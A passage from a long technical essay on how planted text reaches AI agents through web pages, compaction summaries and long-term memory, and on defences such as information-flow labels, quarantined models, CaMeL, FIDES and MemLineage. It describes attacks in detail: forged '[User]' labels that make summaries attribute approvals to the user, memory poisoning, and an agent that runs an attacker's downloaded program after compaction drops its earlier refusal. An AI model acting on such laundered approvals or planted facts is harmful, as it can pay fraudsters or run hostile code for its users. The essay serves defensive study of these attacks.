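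Information theory gives a way to measure how much this helps. Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, define contamination as the amount of information about untrusted input that someone can learn from a program's trusted inputs and outputs. In symbols,

C = I(U; T_out | T_in),

where U is the untrusted input, T_in and T_out are the trusted input and output, and I is the mutual information between U and T_out once T_in is known. A yes or no can carry at most one bit. A ten-digit account number can carry about 33 bits, since log₂(10¹⁰) ≈ 33.2.

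The restriction therefore takes away most of what an attacker could transmit. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that most systems for controlling information flow tolerate a leak of at least one bit per run, but for integrity, the size of an answer is a poor guide to the damage it can do. If an employee asks whether the account on a 40,000-euro invoice matches the one on the supplier's website, and an attacker has changed the website, the assistant answers yes, and the payment depends on that answer. An attacker who can influence repeated answers can also transmit more, since 34 yes-or-no answers are enough to specify any ten-digit number.

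A short answer may also hide the influence completely. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that outputs 1 if a trusted bit and an untrusted bit differ, and 0 if they match. If the trusted bit is random and the user can't see it, the user can't learn anything about the untrusted bit from the output alone, even though flipping the untrusted bit always flips the output.

### Models that resist attacks

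In tests, planted orders now rarely succeed against the best models, so the stranger's line probably had no effect on any particular note. That is a good reason to prefer a resistant model, but these success rates don't cover false statements.

Suppose strangers tamper with 1,000 suppliers' pages in the same way, and the model follows planted instructions 0.2% of the time. About two of the resulting notes will describe the account as verified. If the model otherwise copies the details it finds, as its task requires, all 1,000 notes will contain a false account number.

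Cai and colleagues also tried stronger models as the agent in their scenarios. NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the intended cases of influence with GPT-4.1 mini and 54.7% with Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the stronger model stopped some attacks before the agent acted. But the drop can't be used to measure resistance. TaintBench counts a case as influence if the scenario was designed that way, so its score doesn't distinguish planted text that the model ignored from influence that NeuroTaint missed. Under either explanation, much of the untrusted text still reached the agent's actions.

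### Human authors

Anyone who accepts this argument for models should also accept it for people, because people read untrusted sources too. Its five steps apply almost unchanged to the supplier's accountant, who believed a caller posing as the bank and wrote a false number in good faith. Knowing that she wrote an entry is not enough to determine whether it followed a genuine call or a fraudulent one.

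That comparison doesn't make the model's mark a guarantee, because other people still check an employee's work. There are also reasons to be more careful with the model. The accountant may remember the phone call, and a colleague can ask her about it, whereas a later session of the model may have only the note. Deceiving a thousand accountants usually takes many separate conversations, but a single planted page can reach every assistant that opens it, and many of them may run on the same model and make the same mistake.

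## How summaries and stored memory lose the record of origin

The assistant reads the supplier's page in one session and pays the invoice in another, weeks later. A language model doesn't retain anything between sessions by itself, so the harness has to save whatever later sessions will need. A similar problem occurs within a single long session. Each tool result takes up room in the context window, and when the window is nearly full, the harness has to remove something before the agent can continue.

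Many harnesses handle this with compaction. The harness has a model summarize the conversation, discards the original and continues from the summary. An agent may also have a long-term memory, a store of short texts that later sessions can use.

The supplier's account number loses its record of origin in stages. While the assistant is writing its note, the harness still has the page under a tool tag, along with its address. The note is new text written by the model, and nothing in it points back to the page, so storing the note doesn't restore the connection. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) write in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that current systems have no robust way to track where a stored entry came from.

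Recall can then make matters worse by raising the text's rank. HERMES, an agent that Dash and colleagues studied, copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session. If a sentence from a web page is saved to memory, it rises from the lowest rank, which it had as tool output, to the highest in the next session.

Laundering is any step after which text from an untrusted source looks as if it came from a trusted one. Memory poisoning is an attack that plants text in an agent's memory so that it affects later sessions. An ordinary injection has to be in the context every time the attacker wants it to work, but a poisoned memory needs only one successful write.

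### How planted text gets into memory

Dash and colleagues describe four ways text can enter an agent's long-term memory. The agent may follow an instruction to save something in a text it reads, such as the stranger's line on the supplier's page. It may follow a standing policy in its system prompt, such as saving whatever seems relevant or important. Compaction can also write to long-term memory. Some agents turn a finished task into a saved procedure, or skill, which they follow in later, similar tasks. If the agent revises its skills after each use, it may treat every step that ran without an error as proven, including one an attacker added.

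The study lists nine weaknesses that open these routes: two in the models, two in the prompts and five in the surrounding software. For example, the harness typically stores whatever the model selects, without a further check. An attacker can also make planted text long enough to fill the context, so that compaction happens while the text is still there.

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,240 attacks and ran it on two agents, HERMES and OpenClaw. They measured how often the planted content reached memory and, when it did, how often it affected the agent's response in a later session.

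| Planted text | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: used later, if written | HERMES: written | HERMES: used later, if written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Claim repeated until a summary keeps it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Made-up fact without a command | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| Average over all attack types | 34.3% | 17.4% | 66.7% | 64.7% |

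The made-up fact is the closest match to the false account number. Its chance of both reaching memory and affecting a later session, the product of the two rates, is about 0.5% for OpenClaw and 27% for HERMES. Both agents ran on the same model, gpt-oss-120b, so the gap comes from the harnesses. HERMES has a looser policy on what to save, and its memory is always in the context, whereas OpenClaw's model has to search for an entry.

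These rates could differ with another model. For email, Slack and web browsing, the benchmark also put the planted text next to the user's request, labeled as untrusted external data, instead of having the agent fetch it. The supplier's number would probably reach memory more often than these made-up facts, because the employee asked the assistant to keep it.

Researchers at New Mexico State University developed another attack, GhostWriter. It reached memory about 98% of the time, and the planted memories later took effect about 60% of the time, according to Digital Trends' *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI’s memory*.

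### Planted recommendations

Companies have tried to write to the memory of other people's assistants. Microsoft's *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button?* (2026) describes buttons on websites that open the reader's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

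Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* (2026) adds that the researchers collected these prompts over 60 days and that some of the links arrived by email. The figures cover attempts and do not show how many readers clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction, or whether anyone bought anything as a result.

When a company's link fills in the prompt, the company's words are sent as the user's message, so they get the user's role tag, just as pasted text does.

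There is less evidence of criminal use. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a threat model from Forcepoint in which hidden text on a web page becomes a stored "fact" that an agent relies on in unrelated tasks weeks later. This closely resembles the invoice example, but it is a scenario, not a theft that Forcepoint investigated.

### Forged speaker labels

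Harnesses usually keep messages in separate, labelled fields, but *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) found that some coding agents discard these fields just before they summarize. These agents join all the messages into one string and put a plain-text label, such as "[User]", in front of each.

Anyone can type the label that marks a user's message. If a line on a web page begins with that label, it looks exactly like a real user message once the harness has joined everything together. The summarizing model is supposed to record what the user wanted, so it records the forged line as the user's wish. Better judgement would not obviously prevent this, because the harness removed the evidence of where the line came from before the model saw the text.

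A stranger could use this on the supplier's page to add a statement, labeled as coming from the employee, that the employee had confirmed the new account by phone. After compaction, the assistant would have a record of a phone call that never happened.

Dabirsiaghi planted a forged approval in which the user seemed to give permission to run a certain command without asking again. He tested nine harnesses, each with its own summarization prompt and its own way of passing the conversation to the summarizer. He ran each harness 15 times, spread over three models. Another model judged whether the summary presented the approval as the user's own.

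| How the harness passes on the conversation | Harness | Approval attributed to the user |
|---|---|---|
| One string with plain-text labels | pi, opencode, Aider | 15 of 15 each |
| One string with plain-text labels | OpenHands | 14 of 15 |
| One string with plain-text labels | Cline | 13 of 15 |
| Messages with a separate role field | Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | 0 of 15 each |

The last four harnesses also often included the approval in their summaries, but attributed it to a document. In a separate test on pi, the planted words became a user instruction 87% of the time with the forged label and 6% without it, which is strong evidence that the label causes the misattribution.

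In pi, the approval passed as the user's in every run at every conversation length tested, from about 2,800 tokens to 908,000, close to the model's limit, though there were only three runs at each length. The share of pi's summaries with the false attribution also stayed the same over five rounds of compaction, each of which summarized the previous summary.

### From a false approval to an executed command

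A false line in a summary does no damage until an agent acts on it. Dabirsiaghi measured separately whether an agent would do so, by giving pi's summaries to a simple agent with a command line. The command in the forged approval downloaded a program from the attacker's server and ran it. The test used a harmless program in an isolated container.

In conversations of up to about 26,000 tokens, the agent ran the command in all five runs at each length. At about 112,000 and 263,000 tokens, it did so in two of five runs at each length. In three of the other harnesses, tested with full context windows, the command ran in one of five runs each. The realistic rate for a full window is therefore about 20–40%, although five runs per test are too few to estimate it precisely. In OpenHands, the command ran in four of five runs, apparently because OpenHands truncates each message, leaving much less text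 to summarize.

Dabirsiaghi repeated the test with an approval that really came from the user, and the agent ran the command as often as it had with the forged one, in five of five short runs and two of five long ones. It never ran the command without an approval. The lower rate in long conversations was therefore not a sign that the agent had detected the forgery. In a long conversation the approval is one line among many, and the agent is more inclined to investigate before running a program from the internet, whoever approved it.

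He then attacked pi itself in live sessions. A scripted user asked for help with a failing test, and the agent fetched a setup guide from a server standing in for the attacker's. It inspected the setup program, found reasons for concern and refused to run it. After compaction, the user asked what was next. The agent then ran the command in three of the six sessions where the guide contained the forged line, and in none of the five comparison sessions where the guide was identical except for that line.

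In one recorded session, the summary dropped the agent's refusal but kept its findings, including that the program came over an unencrypted connection and registered the computer with an outside service. The summary also added that the user had approved running the program. Two seconds after the user's question, the agent ran it without inspecting it again.

The counts, three out of six against none out of five, are small enough that all three executions would have fallen in the attacked group about 12% of the time even if the forged line had made no difference. In a further comparison session, the agent ran the command before compaction, which Dabirsiaghi attributes to chance variation in the model. The results also depended on the user's wording, since a bare "ok" led to no executions and a more urgent message led to executions in both groups. The reported figures are for the question that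 separated the groups most clearly. The live test shows that the whole chain can work in a real product, but the staged tests are better evidence that the forged line is the cause.

A summary can also preserve the agent's earlier caution. In another staged test, the transcript contained a thorough inspection by the agent that ended in a refusal, and the agent then ran the command in only one of 40 attacked runs. Forging the agent's own conclusions did not overcome this caution. The summarizing model could check a claim that the program was safe against the inspection recorded in the same transcript, but it had nothing to check a claim that the user had agreed.

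### Repairing the fault

The forged label is a software fault with a known fix. Before joining the messages, the harness can escape the labels by altering any copy of a label inside a message so that it no longer looks like a real one. Alternatively, it can keep the roles in separate fields, as four of the nine harnesses already do. The comparison with SQL injection fails for language models in general, but it works well here because the confusion arises in ordinary code that pastes untrusted text between markers, and ordinary code can prevent it.

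Telling the summarizing model to be careful is much less effective. Gemini CLI's prompt includes a rule against following instructions found in the conversation. Dabirsiaghi applied that prompt to a joined string with plain labels, a format Gemini CLI itself does not use. The rule stopped about 13% of the laundering with an Anthropic model and 25% with an OpenAI model. A summarizer can obey the rule and still write that the user gave an approval, because the rule only forbids following instructions.

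He also tested a check on the finished summary. The harness still has the user's real messages, so it can compare them with everything the summary attributes to the user. Requiring an exact match rejected 72–100% of legitimate statements, because good summaries paraphrase. A better version checks whether a statement is closer to the untrusted text than to anything the user typed. If so, the harness keeps the statement but removes the attribution. This caught 77% of the laundering and wrongly removed the attribution from 2% of legitimate statements. However, the legitimate statements came from only four sessions, and an attacker who imitated the user's phrasing would probably evade this check more often.

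Most of these experiments were staged. The conversations were synthetic, Dabirsiaghi triggered the summaries directly, and outside the live test a minimal agent with no approval prompts acted on them. A sandbox that blocks network access would have stopped this particular command whatever the summary contained. Dabirsiaghi works for Pixee, a security company with an interest in faults of this kind. But he published the code and data, and others can easily check the central claim because the harnesses are open source.

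### How a casual remark becomes a fact

A memory can lose the record of its source even when no one has forged a label. Some agents use a memory product in which a model extracts short factual statements from a conversation and stores them in place of the original words, a process called consolidation. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested two such products, mem0 and LangMem, against a control that stored every message word for word.

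In the main experiment, a message mentions in passing that an employee, Alice, became an administrator last week, when in fact she is only allowed to view files. The memory product stores what it extracts from the message, and an agent later uses that memory to decide whether to grant Alice's requests, deny them or pass them to a person. Both products tested stored her promotion as a plain fact in every trial. In one case, the remark came in the middle of a complaint about a broken coffee machine, and mem0 turned it into a statement that Alice had become an administrator around a particular date.

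With mem0, agents on all five models then wrongly granted 72% of her requests. The agents accepted the false status every time it would have been enough to justify a request, so the figure depends on the mix of requests Kwon chose.

Kwon overstates the result by describing these remarks as hedged. The messages given to mem0 and LangMem were casual, but none contained a word such as "probably" or "reportedly", so the products had no stated doubt to remove. They removed the speaker and the setting. The scoring also favored the control, because a memory counted as laundered only if it contained no sign of who had said it, and the control put the speaker's role before every message.

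A smaller test examined how Zep, a product that stores memories as a network of linked facts, handles real hedges. Zep recorded a rumour of a promotion as fact in 11 of 12 cases and dropped the source of an attributed claim in all 12, but it never recorded a claim marked "probably" as fact.

The same problem can occur without an attacker. In another experiment, Alice really had been an administrator but lost that status in a session the memory product did not process. The stored statement remained, unmarked as out of date, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the correction was part of the same session, both products updated the memory and the agent granted none. An honest supplier that changes banks could cause the same problem, since the assistant's note would still give the old account.

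When Kwon attached a note to the stored fact saying it was unverified, wrong grants of access with mem0 fell from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. A stronger instruction not to trust the memory brought wrong decisions about access down to zero, but only because the agent passed every request to a person, even when the memory was correct.

Giving the agent a second source, a staff directory, worked much better. Agents on all three models tested then made the right decision every time. The directory was always right in this experiment, so the result does not cover cases where an attacker has also changed the directory or somebody filled it in from the same bad source.

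Keeping the doubt in the sentence itself also helps. When Kwon told the extracting model to preserve any hedge or attribution, wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent could still act on confident statements. An attacker can get around this by writing confidently, as the stranger does on the supplier's page. The study also used invented scenarios and mostly small or older models. GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, acted on hearsay only 5% of the time.

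### What remains when the software works correctly

Suppose a harness keeps roles in separate fields, preserves doubts in memory, and records the source of every entry. The assistant's note would then record that the supplier's website gave account 4417 on a certain date. This helps the colleague paying the invoice see that nobody has confirmed the number.

Recording where a claim came from may not help the model much. Kwon also put the false claim about Alice into the prompt in several wordings. As a bare statement, it led to wrong grants 81% of the time. Attributing it to an unnamed user made almost no difference on four of the five models and lowered the rate to 47% on the fifth. Attributing it falsely to the "system of record" gave 81% on all five. Adding "probably" lowered the rate to between 0% and 40%. The models responded to how certain the sentence sounded and mostly ignored its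 stated source.

Filters have trouble with plain statements too. Dash and colleagues tried four injection defences. The best detected 84% of the attacks that contained telltale phrasing, such as a command to remember something, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary content. Retraining another defence on memory attacks closed the gap between the two kinds, but it then detected fewer than half of either.

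Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, used only ordinary false statements. He started from a standard test in which a system answers questions about long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a model wrote three short exchanges asserting a wrong answer, such as that the user had 15 playlists when the real number was 20. These 360 false memories made up about 1.2% of all memories and reduced the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%.

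The memory system was Aegis, which Karunanidhi's own company develops. Aegis screens everything before storing it. In a separate test, its strongest configuration caught 83% of the indirect injections, but Aegis blocked none of the 360 false memories. The filter could not have detected that 15 was wrong without having the right number. A check for contradictions might have found both 15 and 20 in memory, but it would not have shown which was correct.

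Aegis also uses provenance when it decides which memories to retrieve. It gives each memory a score,

score = wₛ · s + wₜ · t + other terms,

where s is the memory's similarity to the question and t depends on the channel it came through. For untrusted channels, such as web pages, t is 0, and for the user's own messages it is 0.7. The weights wₛ and wₜ determine how much each counts. If the other terms are equal, an untrusted memory ranks above a trusted one only when its advantage in similarity is greater than

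0.7 · wₜ / wₛ.

With Aegis's default weights of 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust, that threshold is 0.175. The false memories exceeded it because they were worded like the questions, which gave them a similarity advantage of about 0.32. Accuracy was 31.7% with this ranking and 30% without it, a difference well within what chance could produce.

Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 and 0.35, which raised the threshold to 0.544. He tested the new setting on three versions of the memory.

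| Contents of the memory | Correct answers without trust ranking | With the higher trust weight |
|---|---|---|
| False memories untrusted, everything else trusted | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| False memories and some irrelevant harmless text untrusted | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| No false memories, but the correct evidence is untrusted | 85.8% | 4.2% |

In the second version, the ranking also removed irrelevant text that could have distracted the model, so part of the improvement is unrelated to the attack. In the third version, it removed the correct evidence for every question. Even an untrusted memory with a perfect similarity of 1 now scores below a trusted memory with a similarity of 0.46, and a long history on related topics will nearly always contain enough trusted memories at that level to fill the results.

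Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work, because any weight high enough to stop the attack also shuts out useful untrusted text. He tested only two weights above zero, so this conclusion rests more on the formula than on measurements. He suggests limiting how much of the retrieved text may come from untrusted channels, but has not built such a limit. His findings reflect poorly on his own product, so he is less likely to have tuned the tests in its favour.

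In the supplier's case, the high trust weight would hide both the false account number and the correct delivery times from the same page. The low weight would hide neither. Both outcomes assume the number still has the web page's label when the harness retrieves it. If the harness labels the assistant's notes as internal, the false number gets the same bonus as something the employee typed.

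## Tracking what influenced a text

If a harness labels every note the assistant writes as internal, the label doesn't show that a note drew on the supplier's web page. The harness could instead label each note by what went into it, as information-flow control does. Software outside the model labels each piece of data an agent takes in, passes the labels on to whatever the agent derives from that data, and checks them before a consequential action. Planted text can change what the model writes but not the labels, because the model doesn't control them.

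### How labels combine

The method goes back to Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). A lattice is a set of labels, ordered by how restrictive they are, in which any two labels have a join. The join is the least restrictive label that is still at least as restrictive as both. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe the simplest lattice for integrity. It has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, and U is the more restrictive. If an agent derives z from x and y, then

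ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y),

where ℓ stands for the label and ⊔ for the join. Two trusted inputs give a trusted result, and any other combination gives an untrusted one. In other words, derived data takes the lowest integrity among its inputs.

Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) has a stricter rule, "no read down, no write up". A trusted process may not read less trusted data, and a less trusted process may not write to more trusted data. Applied literally, this would stop the assistant from opening the supplier's page. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, uses a version that suits agents better, in which low-integrity inputs may not raise an item's trust. The assistant may read the page, but whatever it then writes carries the page's label.

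The join rule gives the following labels for the supplier note. The third column shows the labels a tracker would assign if it could trace each line to its source.

| Line of the note | Source | Perfect tracker | Join rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's name | The employee's request | T | U |
| Payment within thirty days | The supplier's genuine text on the page | U | U |
| Account 4417 | The stranger's text on the page | U | U |
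| "Verified", if the model obeyed the planted line | The stranger's text on the page | U | U |

The supplier's name gets a U because the model wrote the whole note after reading the page, so the page could have influenced any word of it. The name would keep its T only if the harness copied it from the request with ordinary code. The genuine payment term and the false account number get the same label because both came from a source that outsiders might have altered.

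A label can also hold more detail than T or U. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes integrity labels that list everyone who could have written to a piece of data. The join of two such labels is the union of their lists, so the note's label would name both the employee and the supplier's website. Confidentiality labels list who may read the data, and their join keeps only the people on both lists.

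Weeks later, the harness loads the note to pay the invoice. The colleague's request is trusted but the note is not, so the combined context becomes untrusted. Kolluri and colleagues require a trusted context for every consequential action, and trusted arguments wherever the action depends on them. The payment fails this check, so the harness blocks it or asks a person, even if the model treats 4417 as the right account. The check only works if the note still has its untrusted label when the harness retrieves it.

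### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Under the join rule, the first web page an agent opens taints the rest of the conversation. If an employee asked for the supplier's delivery times and then for a payment to somebody else, the second request would be blocked. The Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, avoids this by dividing the work between a planner and an isolated, or quarantined, model, as in the design Dongol analyses. The harness stores each untrusted result in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The quarantined model can read the contents but has no tools.

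CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, builds on this pattern. The planning model writes its plan from the user's request alone. For the supplier, the plan might be to fetch the page, have the quarantined model extract the payment term and the account number, and save both. The stranger's line reaches only the quarantined model, which can't add a step to the plan, but the line can still change the values that model extracts. Kolluri and colleagues point out that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return. This rules out some ordinary work, such as carrying out the tasks on today's to-do list, because the assistant would have to read the list to make the plan.

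FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, is more flexible. It labels messages, tool calls and individual arguments, and hides a result in a variable only if adding it to the context would lower the context's integrity or raise its confidentiality. The planner can open a variable if necessary, but the context then takes on the variable's label, and the harness restricts later actions based on that label.

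The planner can also query the quarantined model and fix the type of answer in advance. Suppose a user wants the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and add any it finds to the calendar. The planner first requests a yes or no answer on whether there is a meeting request. If the answer is yes, it has the quarantined model extract the date and participants into a new variable, which it passes to the calendar without reading. FIDES includes the type in the answer's label, so a policy can allow one untrusted bit but block an untrusted paragraph. Whoever wrote the emails can still decide whether a meeting appears in the calendar and what the entry contains.

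Costa and colleagues claim only explicit secrecy for FIDES, although *The LLMbda Calculus* credits it with a proof of noninterference, a stronger property. Explicit secrecy covers the direct movement of secret data into a tool call, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of calls. Like Dongol, Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too strict for a working agent.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

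Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, and 36 attacker goals. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES allowed 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on. An ordinary agent with labels and policy checks also allowed none. The checks were therefore enough to stop these attacks, and the variables are meant to let the agent get more work done while the checks are on.

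The conditions of the test favoured the defence. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could arrive through a field wrongly labelled as trusted. They also reviewed the apparently successful attacks by hand and discounted some, including ones that had only altered text without changing the agent's plan or leaking anything. An attack that put a false account number in a saved note would fall into that category.

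The protection was expensive. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

On an unweighted average over the four environments, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks, the ordinary agent with checks 42% and FIDES 50%. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables. With o1, a model that reasons before it answers, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models are old, and a current one would probably do better.

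Other tasks failed because the policy worked as intended. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as paying a bill. Reading the file lowers the integrity of the context, so the policy blocks the payment. A better model would not prevent these failures, because the payment depends on untrusted text.

In one benchmark task, a user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions in variables, and the model decided from the amount that a large payment was suspicious. The benchmark counted the task as completed, but an operator should worry that the model changed the password without looking at the description.

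*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that CaMeL and ELBA both resisted all 105 AgentDojo attacks in the Slack environment with every model tested. ELBA lets a subordinate model use tools and restricts it only after it reads untrusted data. Both systems resisted every attack even without enforcing policies, so the attacks did not test the policies.

Kolluri and colleagues report that designs like CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, but they argue that the usual comparison is uneven because the protected agent gets no human approvals, while all of the unprotected agent's actions are treated as approved. They prefer to measure the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals. Their own agent, Prudentia, adds to FIDES a planner that can see the labels and policies. It completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES with no approvals and reduced total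 approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label to trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving each task. But the endorsement also labels any planted text the user overlooked in the email as trusted.

Microsoft now offers developers this kind of protection through FIDES, an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. It announced the feature in May 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

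### When everything becomes untrusted

Taint accumulates over time. Suppose that 10% of an assistant's first notes are untrusted, and that each later note draws on five randomly chosen notes from the previous generation. A second-generation note is trusted only if all five of its sources are, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The probability falls to 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, in the third generation and to about two in a million in the fourth.

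This is over-tainting, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion. The paper describes an end state where every piece of data is labelled "everything". The labels are still correct in that untrusted text might have influenced each note, but they no longer distinguish one note from another. If every payment needs an approval, people may start approving payments out of habit, which Costa and colleagues call confirmation fatigue.

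Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, propose keeping only the labels of inputs that mattered to the answer. The harness first runs the model on all the documents. It then works out how well the trusted documents alone would support the same answer, using a score S that is higher when the model gives the answer a higher probability. If

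S(all documents) − S(trusted documents) ≤ λ,

where λ is a tolerance set by the developer, the untrusted documents evidently weren't needed. The harness runs the model a second time without them and returns the new answer with a trusted label.

Suppose the company's signed contract also gives the thirty-day payment term. The model can produce the term without the supplier's page, so a note containing only that term could keep a trusted label. The account number stays untrusted because it appears only on the page, and the model can't produce it otherwise.

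The second run makes the method safe. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate of influence can be wrong and that an attacker can distort it. But the model produces the returned answer without the discarded documents, so those documents can't have shaped its wording, and a mistake reduces the answer's quality but not its security. In a test on pairs of reliable and unreliable news articles, with a retriever that always found the relevant ones, the method improved the label in 39% to 57% of the cases where an improvement was possible. In about a fifth of those improvements, it had dropped a label that the answer needed. If a harness skipped the second run to save money and just relabelled the first answer, each of those errors could let tainted text through as trusted.

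*Sightline* (2026) tests a newer way of estimating which inputs influence a tool call. On AgentDojo it removed more unnecessary labels than seven competing methods, though its lead over the closest, which removed 38.3%, was not statistically significant. It kept the labels on almost all inputs that carried attacks, and no attack got past the integrity policy. This is a good result on a known set of attacks, but an attacker who could test texts against the estimator would look for one whose influence it misses. If the harness relied on the estimate alone, no second run would catch the error.

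Hiding data in variables avoids both over-tainting and guesswork. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), this keeps a firm guarantee but slows the agent considerably, which matters when a user is waiting.

### Masking parts of a web page

Finer labels also reduce over-tainting. A web page mixes the owner's text with comments, reviews and advertisements, and a browsing agent has to see the page to use it. Nikolić and colleagues label the regions of a page separately. Before the agent sees the page, software replaces each untrusted region with a placeholder such as "user comment", so the agent can still find its way around the site. If the agent needs something from a masked region, it sends a quarantined model the region's ID, a question and a return type. The type can be true or false, a whole number, a decimal number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. An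 instruction to visit another website doesn't fit any of these types.

The researchers built ten websites with ten tasks each and also tested the method on GitLab, a platform for software projects. On their own sites, the agent completed about the same share of tasks with masking as without it, but the cost was 1.05 to 1.84 times as high. About 15% of tasks became cheaper because the agent had less clutter to deal with. None of the attacks in a separate security test succeeded. Some GitLab tasks, such as reporting which feature a user had requested, could not be done with restricted answers, so the agent needed the user's approval to receive text from the quarantined model.

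The guarantee requires a correct label on every region. Site owners could supply the labels, and Nikolić and colleagues found that 15 to 30 rules were enough for each of three large sites. If they don't, a language model can infer the labels from the structure of the page, after all visible text is removed so that planted text can't influence the result. This method missed none of the untrusted groups of elements on Reddit, 5.8% on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab. An attacker who can write in one of the missed regions can reach the agent directly.

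Masking would not help with the supplier's page, where the stranger edited text in the owner's region. If a cautious browser masked the whole page, the line addressed to AI systems would never reach the planner, but the planner would still get the account number from the quarantined model. The return type would be a whole number, so 4417 would be accepted. Nikolić and colleagues call this a data-flow attack and acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent it. They suggest separate policies for sensitive actions and confirmation by the user.

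### Carrying labels into memory

In the invoice example, the taint has to last for weeks. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) stores the taint with each memory entry. It also requires whoever writes an entry to sign it, but the agent's signature is just as valid on a summary of a poisoned page.

Each entry therefore also lists its parents, the earlier texts the model was using when it wrote the entry, and gives each parent a weight for how strongly it influenced the entry. The weights can come from a second language model or from the first model's attention values. An entry counts as untrusted if a chain of links connects it to an external source and every link in that chain has a weight above a threshold. The agent can still recall an untrusted entry to answer a question, but a gate refuses any sensitive tool call that relies on it. The assistant's note would have a strong link to the supplier's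 page, so the gate would block the payment.

The threshold is hard to set, because influence fades as an agent rewrites its own notes. Ouyang and Hou model a case in which the weight of the K-th link in a chain is

w = 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1).

The first link has a weight of 0.9 and the fifth about 0.22. A threshold of 0.3 catches a note written directly from the page but no longer detects the page's influence by the fifth rewriting. Ouyang and Hou conclude that such a chain needs a threshold of 0.1 or less. A lower threshold also brings back over-tainting, because it taints more notes that the page barely affected.

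In scripted tests, *MemLineage* blocked three kinds of memory attack, while signatures alone stopped one of them. Ouyang and Hou also ran six banking attacks from AgentDojo. Only one succeeded against an undefended agent with ordinary settings, so they deliberately made the agent vulnerable. All six attacks then succeeded without a defence or with signatures alone, and none succeeded with *MemLineage*. The attacks were fixed in advance. Ouyang and Hou did not test an attacker who probes the system to find its threshold, and they leave that to later work.

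### Binding authority to origin

Louck thinks *MemLineage* tracks the wrong thing. It links texts by estimating how much one influenced another, so an attacker who can lower the estimate can break the chain of links. He describes three ways to disguise a text's origin. The agent may paraphrase the text in its own note, a trusted tool may repeat it in its output, or the attacker may plant several copies so that they seem to confirm one another.

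He calls a defence malleable if one of these steps can raise the authority of an item without anybody trusted agreeing to it. In symbols, let D(x) be the authority that the defence gives to item x, and let τ be any sequence of laundering steps. The defence is malleable if, for some x and τ,

D(τ(x)) > D(x).

A gate that checks only content must treat identical notes alike. If it allows payments based on a note from the company's payment ledger, it also allows them based on a note with the same words from a tampered web page. It can't block the second without blocking the first, so it is either open to manipulation or useless. To separate them, the gate needs an input that doesn't come from the text.

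Louck's design relies on a monitor, software outside the model, that records the origin of each entry when it is written. Entries from the user or a trusted tool may support a consequential action. The agent can still retrieve external content but may not use it to support such an action. Anything derived from external content inherits its status, however the model words it. If a trusted tool receives untrusted input, the monitor treats the tool's output as untrusted, without trying to find out what the tool did with that input.

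A value from an untrusted source can still become usable in two ways. The first is confirmation by at least two independent trusted sources, such as an internal registry and the bank. Louck counts sources as independent only if they have separate identities and administrators and no shared data source. The registry would not count if a clerk had copied the account number into it from the supplier's website. The second is a fresh approval by the user, which is valid once, for one tool, one payee and one amount, so nobody can swap the account number between the approval and the payment.

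Louck tested what happens when an attacker controls some of the trusted sources. No attacks succeeded when the attacker controlled only one source. With two independent sources, 67% succeeded, but requiring three confirmations reduced that to zero. When the two sources shared an administrator, 67% of attacks succeeded if the system simply counted confirmations, and none succeeded if it checked that the sources were independent.

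### Three results about a small model

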